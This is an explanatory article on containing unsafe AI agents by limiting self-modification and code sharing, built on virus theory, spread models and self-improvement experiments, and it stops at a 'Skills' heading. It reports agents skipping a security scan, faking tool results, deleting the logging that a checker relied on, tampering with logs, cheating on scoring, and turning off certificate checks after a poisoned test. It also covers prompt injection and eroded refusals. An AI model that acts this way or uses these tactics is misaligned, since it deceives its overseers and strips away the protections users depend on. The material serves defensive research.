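# Limiting AI self-modification and code sharing to contain unsafe behaviour

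## What the two limits are and what they are meant to stop

Limiting self-modification and code sharing is a containment strategy for AI agents, which are language models equipped with software for using tools, keeping files and acting over many steps. The operator restricts what lasting changes an agent may make to itself and what code, skills and instructions it may pass to other agents. Operators who use these limits assume that some agent will eventually do something they do not allow, and they aim to keep that fault from spreading beyond the agent where it began.

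These limits have become a practical matter because widely used agents now rewrite their own files by design. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can reach the owner's email, payments and files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 220,000 deployed instances. The file that sets an OpenClaw agent's character starts from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which contains the line "This file is yours to evolve." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but nothing enforces this.

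### The parts of an agent, and where it can change them

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time *t* as a pair, (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The scaffold assembles the text the model reads and carries out the actions it selects. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold also stores whatever should last.

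A conversation in progress also shapes what the agent does, but Ren and colleagues treat it as temporary state, which the system usually discards when the task ends. Self-modification means a change that outlasts the task. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts an update only if it has a persistent effect on how the agent acts, but it also requires that the agent be trying to improve its future performance. That second condition is too narrow for containment, because an edit that an attacker provoked does the same damage as one the agent made to get better at its job.

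The scaffold can be split into four parts that behave differently once changed. Together with the weights, these make five places where an agent can alter itself.

The instruction file is a stored text that the scaffold loads into the system prompt (the standing text the model receives before any request) at each start. OpenClaw loads several on the first turn of every new session, including SOUL.md for character and boundaries and AGENTS.md for operating rules. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, points out that one write to such a file can therefore govern everything an agent of this type does afterwards.

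Memory works in a similar way, but some of it lasts longer than the rest. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace*, the agent keeps one log per day and should read today's and yesterday's when it starts. It also keeps a curated file, MEMORY.md, for use in the owner's private sessions. A note in a daily log therefore drops out of routine reading within two days unless the agent copies it into MEMORY.md. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes another store, a database that holds pieces of text with numerical codes for finding related passages. Anyone who wants to remove a memory has to check this database too.

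A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the format as a folder with a text file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. At the start of a session, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the full text when a task seems to call for it. It can run a bundled script without reading it, so a skill may contain code that no model, and perhaps no person, has read.

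That leaves the scaffold's own code and the weights. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) orders changes by depth. Skills and memory are modules that an agent can add or swap. Scaffold code sets the order of steps and how agents coordinate, so editing it reorganises how everything else runs. Changing the weights changes the choices the agent makes.

| Place | How long a change lasts | Who can see it | How easily someone can undo it |
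|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone restores an earlier version or trains again | Nobody directly; testers can only infer it from behaviour | Hard; it takes a saved earlier version |
| Scaffold code | Until someone restores the old code | Anyone who compares versions of the code | Easy with version control, unless the edit also disabled the logs |
| Instruction file | Every session until the next edit | The owner, by reading the file | Easy for the text; its effects may live on in memory |
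| Memory | From days to indefinitely, depending on the store | The owner can read the entries but not how much weight they carry | Partial; the same lesson may sit in several entries |
| Skills | As long as the folder stays installed | Anyone who opens the folder, scripts included | Easy for one copy; other agents may hold more |

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) turns this pattern into a rough score for how hard a layer is to oversee: *g* = *μc*(1 − *r*)/(*o* + *ε*). Here *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* how reversible it is, *o* how observable it is, and *ε* a small constant that prevents division by zero. The instruction file changes most often but scores only 0.02, because an owner can read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61, and weights that the agent can adapt score 0.90. Tallam chose the input values for illustration rather than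 measuring them, so the ranking is a plausible argument about structure.

Tallam ran one small experiment on whether restoring an agent's instruction file undoes the effects of changing it. The agent, built on gpt-4.1-mini, started with a file that asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that asked for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new file, and then restored the original but kept the memories. A second model rated the agent's answers to five workplace tasks for decisiveness on a seven-point scale. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited file with memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. By that measure, 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)).

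The result covers only five tasks and one model family, so it demonstrates that the effect can occur, but the percentage should not be generalised to other settings. It is also less strange than it may sound, since the stored memories came from users who had explicitly asked for speed, and an agent that honours such requests is using its memory as intended. Still, operators can learn from it that restoring the most visible file is not enough to restore the agent.

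### The channels between agents

Agents pass things to one another by several routes, some of which look nothing like communication. The most obvious is the direct message. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a simulated team of six coding agents that could message each other privately and read and write files in a shared workspace. Files are a slower channel, but they remain after the sender has stopped running.

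Skill libraries carry finished procedures. *SkillClaw* (2026) is designed to spread skills among OpenClaw agents that belong to different users. It collects records of everyone's sessions, uses them to revise a common set of skills, and sends the revised skills to all users, so that what one agent discovers can benefit the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that such a scheme depends on controlling how updates spread as well as on the quality of each one. *SkillsVote* (2026), a proposal for governing skill libraries, values skills because people can audit them, keep versions of them and move them between scaffolds, but this portability also makes a bad skill easy to spread.

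Unsafe behaviour can spread through code repositories even when agents don't communicate directly. An agent may download a useful-looking tool from a public repository and bring in a hidden backdoor with it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines this case, among others. Training data is the slowest route, but it reaches the most agents. If a developer trains the next version of a model on records of what agents did, their behaviour helps shape its weights, and every agent running that version inherits the result.

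A limit on code sharing covers only the channels that its enforcer knows about or has physically closed, so an operator who lists these five can still miss another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes for a security test began to use a message board that nobody had approved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that this involved roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

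### Three sources of non-compliant behaviour

Non-compliant behaviour here means anything an agent does that the operator or the applicable rules do not allow. It can start with an outside attack. Wang and colleagues planted false memories, altered identity files and malicious skills in a live OpenClaw agent, then sent it a triggering request, usually in a later session. The agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average without the planted material, and in 64% to 74% on average with it, depending on the kind of file the attack used.

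Unsafe behaviour can also start by accident, without an attacker. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that begins to offer refunds nobody requested because it remembers real cases in which refunds were followed by good ratings.

The remaining source is the system's own goals. An agent may pursue an end that its operator did not set, or pursue a set task by means that its operator would forbid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the persistence that lets a model solve long problems also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. The starkest case so far is that of the message-board agents, which coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied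 their conduct at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

These categories overlap. The refund agent and the cheating agents both found a shortcut to a good score, which could count as either an accident or a problem with their goals. Telling the two apart also takes time that an operator may not have; the investigators of the July incident needed six days on site for what they call a brief investigation. Containment is meant to work whatever the cause, because a behaviour has to be stored somewhere to last and has to travel through some channel to spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) makes this point about tool libraries, where an agent may keep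 reusing a flawed early tool whether the flaw came from clumsy coding or from an intruder.

How strong the limits need to be depends on the cause of the unsafe behaviour. An outside attacker will try again after a failed attempt. Accidental drift happens through a series of edits that each look reasonable, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time may approve them all. An agent with a goal of its own may look for a way around the restriction, so a rule that prevents honest mistakes may not be enough.

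### One habit among 99 agents

An operator might run 99 coding agents on one model. Each agent has its own instruction file, memory and skills, and can take skills from one shared library and add skills to it. The operator requires a security scan before any new code goes into use.

An agent has a change to deliver, but the scan keeps timing out. The agent finds an option in the build command that skips the scan, uses it, and finishes the task. Neither limit applies yet, because although the agent has broken a rule, it has not made a lasting change to itself or sent anything to anyone. Only ordinary permissions could have stopped it, such as ones that prevent agents from skipping the scan.

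When a session ends, the agent loses the habit along with the conversation unless it has written the habit down. Suppose it notes in its memory that skipping the scan avoids failed builds, and later adds a rule to its instruction file. It then writes a skill for releasing code, with a script that sets the option to skip the scan. OpenClaw gives skills in an agent's own workspace precedence over others of the same name, so in a system built that way the new skill could displace the operator's. The limit on self-modification would interrupt the habit at this point. The operator could make the instruction file read-only and require changes to memory and skills to pass a check before they take effect (an admission gate). The agent might rediscover the shortcut another day, but it would not start each session already knowing it.

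If the gate is missing or lets the skill through, the agent can publish it to the library as a faster way to release code. The other 98 agents see the skill's name and description the next time they start. Those with code to release load the skill and run its script, perhaps without reading it. The limit on code sharing would interrupt the spread of the habit at this step. The library could block the skill, or each receiving agent could refuse any skill that the operator has not approved.

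Once the receiving agents have recorded in their own memories that the quick release worked, deleting the skill from the library no longer removes the habit. The operator must then apply the limit on self-modification in up to 98 more places. The two limits overlap here because, in Ren and colleagues' account, a skill is a stored update to an agent's own configuration that other agents can reuse. An agent that installs another agent's skill is therefore both receiving code and modifying itself. If the operator locks the instruction files but leaves the library open, agents can still modify themselves by installing skills.

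The shortcut could also spread without the library. The agent could describe it in a message. If several agents work in the same code repository, a single edit to its build settings would switch off the scan for all of them, even though the others hadn't learned the shortcut. An operator who trains the model on records of successful sessions could train the habit into the weights that all 99 share. Because they already share those weights, a second agent that meets the same slow scan may well find the same shortcut without any contact with the first.

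## Why limiting change and exchange should slow spread

The scan-skipping skill spreads through the 99 agents much as a computer virus spreads through the users of a shared machine, and the reasoning behind both limits goes back to early work on viruses. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), first written in 1984, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes altered, into their code. The definition covers only how the program spreads, so a virus need not do any harm. Cohen described one that would ask the user's permission, compress a program file to save disk space and attach itself to the result. Agents would likewise take up the scan-skipping skill because it helps them finish their work, so an operator cannot assume that a spreading habit will look like an attack.

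Cohen also tested the idea on a shared Unix machine. He hid a virus at the start of a new program for displaying file structures and offered the program on the machine's bulletin board. In each of five trials he obtained every access right within an hour, and the average was under thirty minutes. The virus exploited no flaw in the software. Whenever someone ran an infected program, the virus ran with that person's permissions and could write to their files. When an agent runs a script from another agent's skill, the script likewise runs with the first agent's permissions.

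### Three ways to prevent spread

According to Cohen, a virus can spread because users share information, recipients can pass on what they receive, and their machines can run information as a program. When all three conditions hold, a virus can reach anyone connected to its starting point by a chain of sharing. An operator can therefore limit the spread by restricting sharing, how far shared information travels, or what can run as a program.

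Stopping all sharing prevents spread, because a user who receives nothing can't be infected by others. A milder version divides users into closed groups, so that an infection stays in the group where it started. Cohen noted that this protection fails when people have access to several groups at once, as they often did in military systems. A coding agent that works for two teams would connect them in the same way.

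Cohen proposed limiting how far information can spread by counting how many times it has been shared, a count called its distance. Each act of sharing adds one to the distance, and anything a program produces takes the highest distance among its inputs. Nobody can use information whose distance is above a set threshold. If someone shares a file at distance 8 with a process at distance 2, the process rises to distance 9, and everything it produces afterwards has a distance of at least 9. With a threshold of one, a user can accept files from a trusted colleague without worrying about whom that colleague trusts.

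Tracing exactly which input affected which output is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the system grows. Operators therefore have to estimate, and a cautious estimate marks some harmless information as unusable. Cohen expected systems that rely on such estimates to move towards complete isolation. The problem is worse with AI agents, because a model processes everything in its context together. Under Cohen's rule, an agent that opens one message that has been passed on many times has to mark all its later work in that task as having been passed on just as many times, even if the message had no effect on that work.

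The remaining approach is to limit what a recipient can do with information. Cohen's example is a system that can only display files. A virus cannot establish itself there, because infection requires changing something that the system will later interpret as a program. An agent's instruction file, memory and skills fit this description, and the limit on self-modification protects them. The limit does not stop an agent from acting on a bad message and forwarding it within the current task.

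Cohen thought that only limits on sharing and on passing along what has been shared were of practical interest, because development work needs programs that can change and people who can use each other's results. He concluded that sharing and protection against viruses might be incompatible. An operator who limits code sharing therefore also decides how much useful exchange to give up.

### Why no checker can catch every virus

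An operator might hope to avoid this trade-off by leaving sharing open and screening everything that passes. Cohen proved that no screening program can be perfect. His proof supposes that a perfect one exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a checker, D, accepts any program, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that contains a copy of D and begins by running D on CV itself.
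3. If D answers that CV is a virus, CV carries on without infecting anything. CV is then not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program. CV is then a virus, and D was wrong.
5. D gives a wrong answer about CV in either case, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Watching what programs do has the same limit as reading their code. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, is a virus by Cohen's definition if it compiles a new version of itself, though a legitimate one. Whether a particular run does anything improper depends on the source code the compiler receives, so the observer has to judge that code, which the proof shows nobody can do perfectly.

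The proof leaves a good deal of room for imperfect checkers. Cohen (1984) pointed out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that any given virus can be detected by some checker, although for any given checker there is a virus that can evade it. A checker can also refuse every program it cannot clear, which stops the viruses but also blocks many harmless programs. The operator of an admission gate for skills likewise has to choose between admitting some bad skills and rejecting some good ones.

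Anyone who can run the gate's checks, including an agent, can revise a skill until it passes. This is a more ordinary weakness than programs like CV, which are unlikely to be the main problem in practice. Cohen similarly worried that an attacker who knows an alarm's threshold can stay below it. An operator therefore needs some limits that work even when nobody has recognised the bad item, such as a cap on how many agents a new skill can reach before a person reviews it.

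### Why any text can act as an instruction

Cohen wrote that there is "no fundamental distinction" between information used as data and information used as a program, since information has meaning only when something interprets it. Software developers can still enforce a distinction for particular uses. For example, attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and poorly written software ran them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that developers solved this by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's text, so the text can never become a command. This works because a database language has a formal grammar that separates commands from values.

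Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and developers train language models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A sentence in an email or a code comment can therefore redirect an agent that was only supposed to read it, an attack called prompt injection. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that text messages and files could carry a behaviour from agent to agent. Freezing a model's weights does not prevent this, because the model can still follow instructions in the text it reads. Cohen observed that, similarly, a fixed interpreter, such as one for the Basic programming language, can still run infected programs.

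Researchers have not settled to what extent better models could restore the distinction between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible if a model represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed how the model represents data. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and their method rotates the lists that belong to data, so the model receives the same word in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and resisted prompt injection better in standard tests.

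Separating instructions from data helps but is not a guarantee, and someone still has to decide which text counts as data. This is especially awkward when agents share skills, because a skill is text that the receiving agent is supposed to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. For now, an operator has to enforce the separation outside the model, in the software that controls which files an agent can write and which items reach it.

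### The threshold model

If gates are imperfect and any text may carry a behaviour, some faults will get out of the agent where they began. Whether they then die out or multiply depends on the reproduction number R, which epidemiologists use for diseases and which here means the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a behaviour. Cohen had already suggested that the mathematics of infectious disease might suit computer viruses. A simple version for agents is

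R = c × p

where *c* is the number of contacts that an affected agent makes before someone cleans it, and *p* is the chance that a contact takes up the behaviour and passes it on. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, derive a formula of the same form for agents that hand unsafe plans to one another.

With ten contacts and a chance of 0.3, R is 3. One case leads on average to 3 more, then 9, then 27, then 81, so a fleet of 99 would run out of unaffected agents by about the fourth round. If the operator halves the contacts to five, or halves the chance to 0.15, R is 1.5. The behaviour still spreads, but it needs nine rounds instead of four to pass 100 cases in total. Halving both gives 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. Each round is now smaller on average than the one before, and the expected total, including the original case, is

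1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

Because the factors multiply, two moderate restrictions together can bring R below 1 even if neither would alone. One strong restriction can also be enough, since with ten contacts any *p* below 0.1 keeps R under 1. An operator who doubts that a gate can be that reliable has reason to reduce contacts too.

Both limits reduce the number of contacts, *c*, which Wu and colleagues break down as λ/γ. Here λ is the rate at which an affected agent passes things on, and γ is the rate at which affected agents recover or someone isolates them. Limiting code sharing lowers λ. Limiting self-modification raises γ, because a habit that an agent cannot write down usually ends with the session. A gate that checks incoming skills before an agent installs them lowers the other factor, *p*, and helps enforce both limits.

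In such models, faster cleaning greatly reduces spread but may not stop it. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that copy themselves between agents, projects that its version of R would be between 21 and 32 if each agent had five contacts per cycle and operators cleaned 5% of affected agents each cycle. If operators cleaned half of them instead, the same formula would give roughly 1.6 to 2.4, which is still above 1. These projections use the success rates of the study's own attacks and assume that every agent has the same number of contacts.

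A channel that reaches many agents can also cancel the benefit of a good gate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security study of AI trading systems, points out that cutting *p* to a tenth has no benefit if the number of contacts grows tenfold. On a message board or in a library that every agent reads, an affected agent's contacts include every other agent. For the fleet of 99, *c* would be 98, and the operator would have to keep *p* below about 1% to hold R under 1.

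R is an average, and individual cases vary widely. If the first agent has ten contacts and a 0.3 chance of affecting each, the chance that it affects no other agent is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). With five contacts and a 0.15 chance for each, that rises to 44%, but some outbreaks will still grow well beyond four agents before they stop.

The formula assumes that each agent responds to a contact independently of the others. Agents that run on the same model are likely to respond alike, so a behaviour that one of them adopts may suit nearly all of them. Two agents that exchange files all day also add to the count of contacts without exposing any new agents. Spread also depends on how the agents are connected. Realistic values of *p* have to come from experiments.

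The formula also assumes that all agents are identical, which can hide an outbreak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented values for two groups, networked agents and more isolated agents that use some of the networked agents' files. On average, one affected networked agent leads to 0.75 further networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while one affected isolated agent leads to 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone the behaviour would die out, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But the groups keep reinfecting each other, and the combined R is 1.092. This is the largest eigenvalue of the table of four numbers, which gives the growth per round once the mix of groups has settled. An operator who tested each group separately would miss the problem. In the same example, controls that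 lower all four numbers, without bringing any of them to zero, reduce the combined R to 0.381.

Agents may also differ greatly in how much they transmit. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected earlier in the runs passed the attack to nobody, while the most infectious fifth accounted for 62% of the spread. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) measured sharing on Unix machines and found that a few users seemed to account for most of it. He suggested that protecting them would slow a virus considerably. An operator can use this unevenness by putting the strictest limits on the agents whose output the others read most.

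R does not measure how often new cases begin. Cohen dismissed the idea that a virus could arise by chance, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. Agents differ from his programs because they can invent shortcuts during ordinary work. Wu and colleagues give the chance of at least one such start in *M* independent decisions as 1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*, if every decision carries the same small chance *q*. If *q* is one in 100,000 and each of the 99 agents makes 1,000 decisions a day, the chance of at least one start per day is about 63%. With R at 0.75, each start would affect about four agents on average. The two limits can lower the number of agents affected per start, but they do little to reduce the number of starts.

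### The evolutionary argument

The threshold model follows one behaviour at a time. Over a longer period, many behaviours compete for a place in agents' files, and an evolutionary argument concerns which kinds will become common. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this success. None of these principles requires genes, so they can apply outside biology.

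Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents will meet all the conditions for natural selection. Companies and users adapt agents to different tasks, which creates variation. Later agents resemble earlier ones because developers build on existing versions and agents can imitate one another. Hendrycks stresses that this similarity is enough for inheritance, which does not require reproduction. Success is unequal because people keep and copy some agents more than others. He expects some harmful traits to spread under these conditions. An agent that only appears useful may win customers, and one that is awkward to switch off may last longer.

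Copying could change a fleet quickly. In a hypothetical library, 10% of the release skills skip the security scan, and agents copy these twice as often as the others because they are faster. Their share rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, after one round and 78% after five, even if no agent intends this. If a gate blocks half of the attempted copies of the scan-skipping skills, they lose their advantage and their share stays at 10%.

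Limiting self-modification weakens variation, because agents that cannot rewrite themselves produce fewer new variants. Limiting code sharing weakens inheritance, because agents can no longer copy what worked for another. Unequal success largely remains, since a faster agent still looks better to its users.

The evolutionary argument partly conflicts with the threshold model. Stopping agents from changing themselves also keeps them alike, and similar agents tend to be vulnerable to the same fault. Hendrycks himself notes that farmers plant different varieties so that one disease cannot destroy a whole field. An operator could reduce the conflict by deliberately adding variety, for instance by running several different models, while still preventing agents from creating their own variants.

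Critics of Hendrycks reply that people also select among agents deliberately. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose traits such as docility. They argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems when people with foresight do the choosing. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures and would work in software as well as in living things, so the disagreement is about who does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for being useful to them, which encourages flattery rather than a drive to dominate.

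Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He argued that firms choose their agents under competitive pressure, so their deliberate choices often favour the same traits that natural selection would. Firms may also be unable to withdraw an agent their business depends on. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adds a problem that would remain even without competition. In his model, people decide how much computing power each AI design receives, but the AIs determine which new designs are available. If deceiving human evaluators gets a design more resources than its ability alone would, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests that objective tests might reduce this risk. His model leaves out communication between AIs, so it cannot show what effect code sharing would have.

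The comparison with domestication is most convincing where people choose what to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems, and developers control training. They don't have the same control over skills and memories. In an open skill library, for example, the agents themselves decide which skills to publish and use. An operator who wants to select among skills as a breeder selects among animals must first restrict that copying, so the critics' reply is also a reason for the limits. However, control over copying does not help an operator who chooses badly. An operator who rewards agents only for fast releases will end up favouring those that skip the scan, whether or not they can share the skill.

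## How agents that change themselves lose their safeguards

Rewarding only fast releases can spread an unsafe habit through a fleet. A single agent that edits itself and keeps whichever edits score well is under the same pressure, even if it has no contact with other agents. Some of the resulting failures are induced, meaning that an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, supplies a poisoned test, malicious task or bad skill, and the agent's own learning makes the harm last. Others are spontaneous, meaning that the agent loses a safeguard while working on ordinary tasks. Operators can reduce induced failures by screening outside inputs, but spontaneous failures require a check on the agent's own changes.

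### Scaffold code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for an AI system that rewrites its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents that score well have better odds, and so do those with few offspring.
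2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent takes a coding test of 10 tasks, and larger ones if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents could not change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it was given, up from 20.0%. SWE-bench is a test built from repairs to real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, progress soon slowed, so the gains depended partly on agents getting better at editing themselves.

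The improvements also carried over to a different model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had developed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When both agents were run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%. An operator who replaces the model therefore keeps the changes the old one made to the scaffold, presumably including any harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes and found no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents, but they did find one that cheated. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers gave the system the goal of fixing this. Their scaffold added special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran, and a model that faked a tool call tended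 to copy the markers too. A checking program could therefore catch fakes by looking for markers in the model's own text.

After 150 rounds, one agent had actually reduced the model's faking of results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers the checker looked for. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker found none, whether or not the model was still faking its results.

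This failure was spontaneous, and it happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents. Cheating was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding the program was not enough because it relied on records that the agent's own scaffold produced. To protect a monitor, an operator also has to protect the logging code that feeds it.

A scaffold can lose a safeguard without anything that resembles cheating. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls, to improve a coding agent running on Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds, using only harmless programming exercises. They then tested the agent with requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen safety test. The share of requests it refused fell from 36.3% before the optimisation to 5.6% afterwards, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

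The new workflow, which generated three answers and picked the best, looked harmless. But the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, and a more detailed answer to a request for malware is usually more harmful. Telling that step to consider safety lowered the success rate only to 77.5%. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved itself by making several attempts and having a model choose among them. Its main tests measured coding ability, so a fall in refusals would not have affected the agents' scores.

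### A poisoned test

A self-improving agent also depends on whoever wrote its test. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether an attacker who controls only the test could make later generations of an agent write insecure code. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs. The compiler also passes this behaviour on to each new version of itself that it compiles, even if the new version's source code is clean.

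Roesner and Kohno's main test consisted of five small tasks in which an agent had to write code to fetch a web page over an encrypted connection. Such code normally checks the server's certificate, which stops an attacker from impersonating the server. The test servers all presented certificates that would fail this check, so an agent could pass only by switching it off. Developers sometimes have good reason to do that with an internal server, but an agent could carry the habit over to public websites, where it would make the connection unsafe without causing any visible error.

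The researchers tested this attack on three systems that rewrite their own scaffolds: the Darwin Gödel Machine, its successor Hyperagents, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). Each evolved agent then solved ten ordinary tasks three times. In the runs where the attack succeeded, all 30 solutions switched off the certificate check. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the same test never switched it off. When fetching something from the web was a minor part of another job, such as installing a software package, the contaminated agents still disabled the check in at least 10 of 15 solutions.

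The attack often failed, however. The Darwin Gödel Machine normally instructs its agents to propose general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and Roesner and Kohno had to change that instruction before the attack worked. Even then, it succeeded only with Qwen3.5-397B. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided making the unsafe option the default. But the attack succeeded completely against the same Sonnet model under SICA and Hyperagents, whose instructions for improvement are more open-ended. Each condition had only one or two runs, so the figure of 30 out of 30 shows how consistently a contaminated agent behaves but gives little idea of how often contamination would occur.

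SICA's safeguard, three model-based reviewers that examine every proposed edit, did not help. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed switching off the check everywhere because doing so raised the score. In the Sonnet run, the agent called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed to restrict it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule survived. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure edits. It approved the first bad edit on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the test, then required a safer version in the next generation.

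To test how long the contamination would last, the researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue evolving on different tests. The table shows how many solutions, out of 30, still disabled the certificate check afterwards.

| Test used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned test again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
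| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security test with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A test written to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had no effect because it did not reward removing the bad rule. The general security test failed because its certificate task did not mention encrypted connections, so it often did not trigger the habit, and the agent could pass without losing it. Only a test aimed at this flaw worked, and an operator can write such a test only after finding the flaw. Even after that test, some form of the unsafe rule or tool remained in the scaffold in two of the three systems. An operator who has kept earlier versions would do better to restore one from before the contamination, if they can tell when it began.

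In preliminary runs with Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 also spontaneously found the hidden tests and model answers in the version history of its working folder and used them to pass. Roesner and Kohno blocked this access before the main runs.

### Memory

An agent that cannot change its code may still keep notes on its work, and these can weaken the model's safety training without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past attempts, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. They let it work on SWE-bench for three rounds, then put its strategies into the model's context and gave it RedCode-Gen's requests for malicious code. Adding the strategies lowered the model's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests it carried out successfully from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused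 nor succeeded.

Nobody had planted anything harmful in this agent's experience, so the loss of safeguards was spontaneous. The cause is less clear, because the experiment only compared a memory full of strategies with no memory at all. The model may have been responding to particular lessons, or to a context full of coding work in which refusing had never been the right answer.

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or other affected people in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the histories. The researchers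 wrote the histories by hand to make a shortcut tempting, so this figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often such histories would arise in real use.

A longer simulation came closer to answering that. The researchers ran a customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The memory of that one refund was enough to change its behaviour, so an operator who tests such an agent only occasionally may not notice the change until it has granted unreasonable refunds to many customers.

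The researchers found that a simple instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules partly remedied the problem. SE-Agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its rate of unsafe choices in the feedback cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates remained far from their levels without memory.

### Skills

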